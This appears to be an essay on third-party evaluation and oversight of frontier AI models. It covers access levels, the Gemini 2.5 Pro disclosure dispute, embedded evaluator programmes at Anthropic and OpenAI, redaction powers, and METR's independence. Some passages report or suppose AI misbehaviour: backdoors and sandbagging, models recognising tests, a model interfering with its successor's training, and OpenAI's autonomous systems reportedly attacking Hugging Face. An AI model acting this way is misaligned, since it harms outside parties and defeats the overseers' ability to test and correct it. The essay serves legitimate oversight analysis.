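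AL3 gives evaluators white-box access, which includes seeing and changing the model's internal activity, along with full internal test reports and details of the training data. This offers the best chance of finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Charnock and colleagues regard AL3 as experimental and wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

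Stein-Perlman's 2024 requests span the lower two levels. Access to a version without safeguards belongs to AL1, and permission to fine-tune, which he called ideal, belongs to AL2. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, which have at times provided parts of it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses.

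Recent evaluations mostly provide the model access that AL1 requires, but fall short of the 20 business days that even AL1 sets as a minimum. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 shows why it helps to consider access, time and information separately. METR had black-box access with visible reasoning, which fits AL1, and half the required time, but the 212 benchmark scores and the interview gave it more information than AL1 requires. The levels are less clear about time than about access. The paper sets the same 20-day minimum for AL1 and AL2, yet describes evaluators at AL1 as lacking the time to design their own tests. The paper also relies on public information, so it could have missed deeper access that companies kept confidential.

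Each increase in access raises the security risk. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model or study its filters learns how to defeat its safeguards, and that knowledge could leak. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another. Companies can limit these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts with logged activity, or by having them work on site.

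These precautions take staff time, and the people who know how to set them up may be busy with a release. Longer evaluations need more supervision and may delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. They also note that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation period. With log-probabilities, for instance, an evaluator needs fewer samples to get a reliable result. But evaluators also need time to use extra access and read extra documents.

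### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release, including through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report would follow. The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no card because Google considered the release experimental, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK institute had taken part in the testing.

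The model card appeared on 16 April and did not mention external testing. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and complained that the card had no substantive detail about external evaluations (Fortune, 2025).

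Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said that its models underwent safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google told TIME magazine, however, that it had given the model to the UK institute only after the release on 25 March. It also named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. The two statements are compatible, but someone reading only the first would probably have assumed that the institute tested the model before its release.

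The public could already use the model in March, and according to PauseAI the April version was essentially the same, so it would be a weak defence for Google to argue that an experimental release is not a full deployment and that the institute tested the model early enough. The letter's complaint about disclosure is even stronger, because Google had promised at Seoul to be transparent about its risk assessments, yet it took five months and a public campaign to find out when a government institute had received the model.

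### Britain's access in autumn 2026

Anthropic had regularly given the UK institute its models before release, but in September 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. METR had 10 business days with the same model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

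Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. Politico reported that a senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies" (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

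The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American companies may again share unreleased models with the institute, but the change does not require them to.

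## Embedded evaluators and control over what is published

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some external evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator uses the company's equipment, reads internal documents and, if the terms allow, questions staff. Working inside can reveal far more than a week of testing from outside, but it makes the evaluator depend on the company for almost everything it sees.

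Several things can make such an evaluator less independent. The company might pay the evaluator or give it something valuable for free. Staff at the two organisations might be friends or former colleagues. The company might choose the questions or control what the evaluator publishes. If the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, the evaluator has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the other terms are good.

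### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

Stein-Perlman only briefly recommended testing models before internal use. Apollo Research developed the point at length in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), which argues that a model with aims its developer does not want could do serious damage before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as how it responds when a model behaves worryingly, and an evaluator cannot learn about those by testing the model. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, makes tests of the finished model even less informative.

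Apollo Research's main example was an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The behaviour arose well before OpenAI had a finished model, so Apollo argued that no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it. Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the argument about procedures is hard to dispute, because a company's response to an incident is not a property of its model.

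METR had been gaining deeper access more gradually, by reviewing the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For a review published the following March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updates* lists five of these reviews by November 2026.

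Even with greater access to Anthropic's information, METR concluded in May 2026 that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the results were weak evidence of the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and earlier research showing that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

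A review of this kind starts from the company's own argument, so the company largely chooses the questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. The terms let any of the companies withdraw silently.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not the others followed. He cited banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks, as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful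 Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quoted the pledge to attack the comparison with banking.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with a similar pledge on 12 September, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Altman also used the phrase "employee-like access".

The companies made a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise, as described, without letting evaluators work inside it. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, it presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz found the claim about the Accord plausible, but took the omission of the pledge as a sign that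 OpenAI was retreating from it.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

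A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has the largest assignment whose terms are public, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, whether training encourages this, and whether evaluations can bring it out. They will also examine models that OpenAI uses internally. METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, have defined tasks within the programme.

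Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review, starting in early December, of the tests that OpenAI runs after training to detect problems such as deception. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

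Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment from the company it is evaluating, but both accept help in kind. Anthropic gave METR free tokens (units of model use that customers normally pay for), and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and supplying its devices and workspace.

The main criticism of OpenAI's programme is that its evaluators have far less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation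 becomes substantive.

Von Arx's point about employees is practical. They can tell an evaluator what it has missed, whereas an evaluator that receives only the documents it requests has to know what to ask for. Messages between colleagues could also reveal things it didn't know to ask for, because people write them without an evaluator in mind.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can follow a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. These are real concessions, but the lack of an industry standard does not answer the criticism, because Altman had set a standard himself. Transluce, which had an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its own access was "not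 comparable" to that standard. The programme may still grow into what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

OpenAI's list of approved contacts can protect staff as well as the company, because employees on the list take less risk when they answer evaluators' questions. But OpenAI also knows from the list who is talking to the evaluators, which may deter an employee with a serious complaint.

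### Who decides what the public may read

The terms of METR's 2023 pilots gave it no right to make its findings public. In some 2026 evaluations, the company still had final approval over what was published. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it, a requirement disclosed at the top of the post (METR, 2026).

The embedded programmes let companies redact particular information instead of approving what is published. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information. It also decides what falls within those categories, according to EconoTimes, so they limit its redactions only if it applies them fairly.

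At OpenAI, Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affect its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. These rights are valuable because, without them, a company with the power to approve a report could remove a finding without readers knowing that anything was missing.

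Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee is above OpenAI's management and will see material withheld from the public. But it is part of OpenAI's own governance, and Transluce does not describe any duty for it to publish anything.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from the pilot about the risks of those models. This partly defeats the pilot's purpose, since evaluators had asked to work inside companies largely because serious risks can arise in such models long before release.

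### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most revealing test of these arrangements so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked on the study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

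In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

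On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assesses what Anthropic had told the public in August. The review agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

METR could make this criticism because it had read the private version of the August report. In public, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic also wrote that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but that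 wording concealed how close to two the company thought it was. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator with access only to the model could not have found this discrepancy.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety concern, but the information would also be valuable to Anthropic's competitors, so readers cannot tell how much safety and commercial interests each influenced the redactions. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a wider power than the one it described in October, so the result is a poor guide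 to how the predefined categories will work.

Readers can examine METR's calculation from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets only 1.4, either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

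Even this part of the case rests partly on trust, because outsiders cannot run the unreleased models that produced some of the scores. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.) Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, which readers would need to judge what happens next.

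METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts cannot offer a different reading.

At a TechCrunch event in October, Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need suitable expertise, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let lawmakers read the evidence without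 giving it to competitors.

### The dispute over METR's independence

In September, before METR's team of six started work, Gyges had argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. His most serious objection concerned personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

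He also thought METR was much too small. It had about 35 employees, few of them working directly on evaluations, while Anthropic had thousands. On money, he pointed out that free tokens can be worth millions of dollars. He also traced $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspected that the money had been meant for METR all along but admitted he could not prove it. Finally, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had and send the evaluators away, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

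METR's published policies address part of this. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It also takes no compensation for its risk assessments. These rules cover direct payment but not the kind of indirect funding Gyges described, and disclosing a friendship does not remove the conflict of interest. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should make it easier to hire staff and to manage without free tokens, but six people are still very few for a company of Anthropic's size.

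METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its policies are. An evaluator unwilling to criticise its friends would be very unlikely to have published the May and November reviews, and the November review embarrassed Anthropic on a matter of great public interest. But in its report on the exercise with four companies, METR acknowledged that it depends on strong working relationships with them and that this affected its decisions, including which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Gyges was too quick to dismiss METR, but the ties he described probably matter when the evidence is ambiguous and METR has to decide how hard to press the companies.

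Stein-Perlman's strongest objection is about authority, and METR cannot fix that problem by behaving well. OpenAI has the same problem, since Transluce may be writing up its pilot there while negotiating access for the next assessment. Only a law or an enforceable contract could take the decision to continue away from the company. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.
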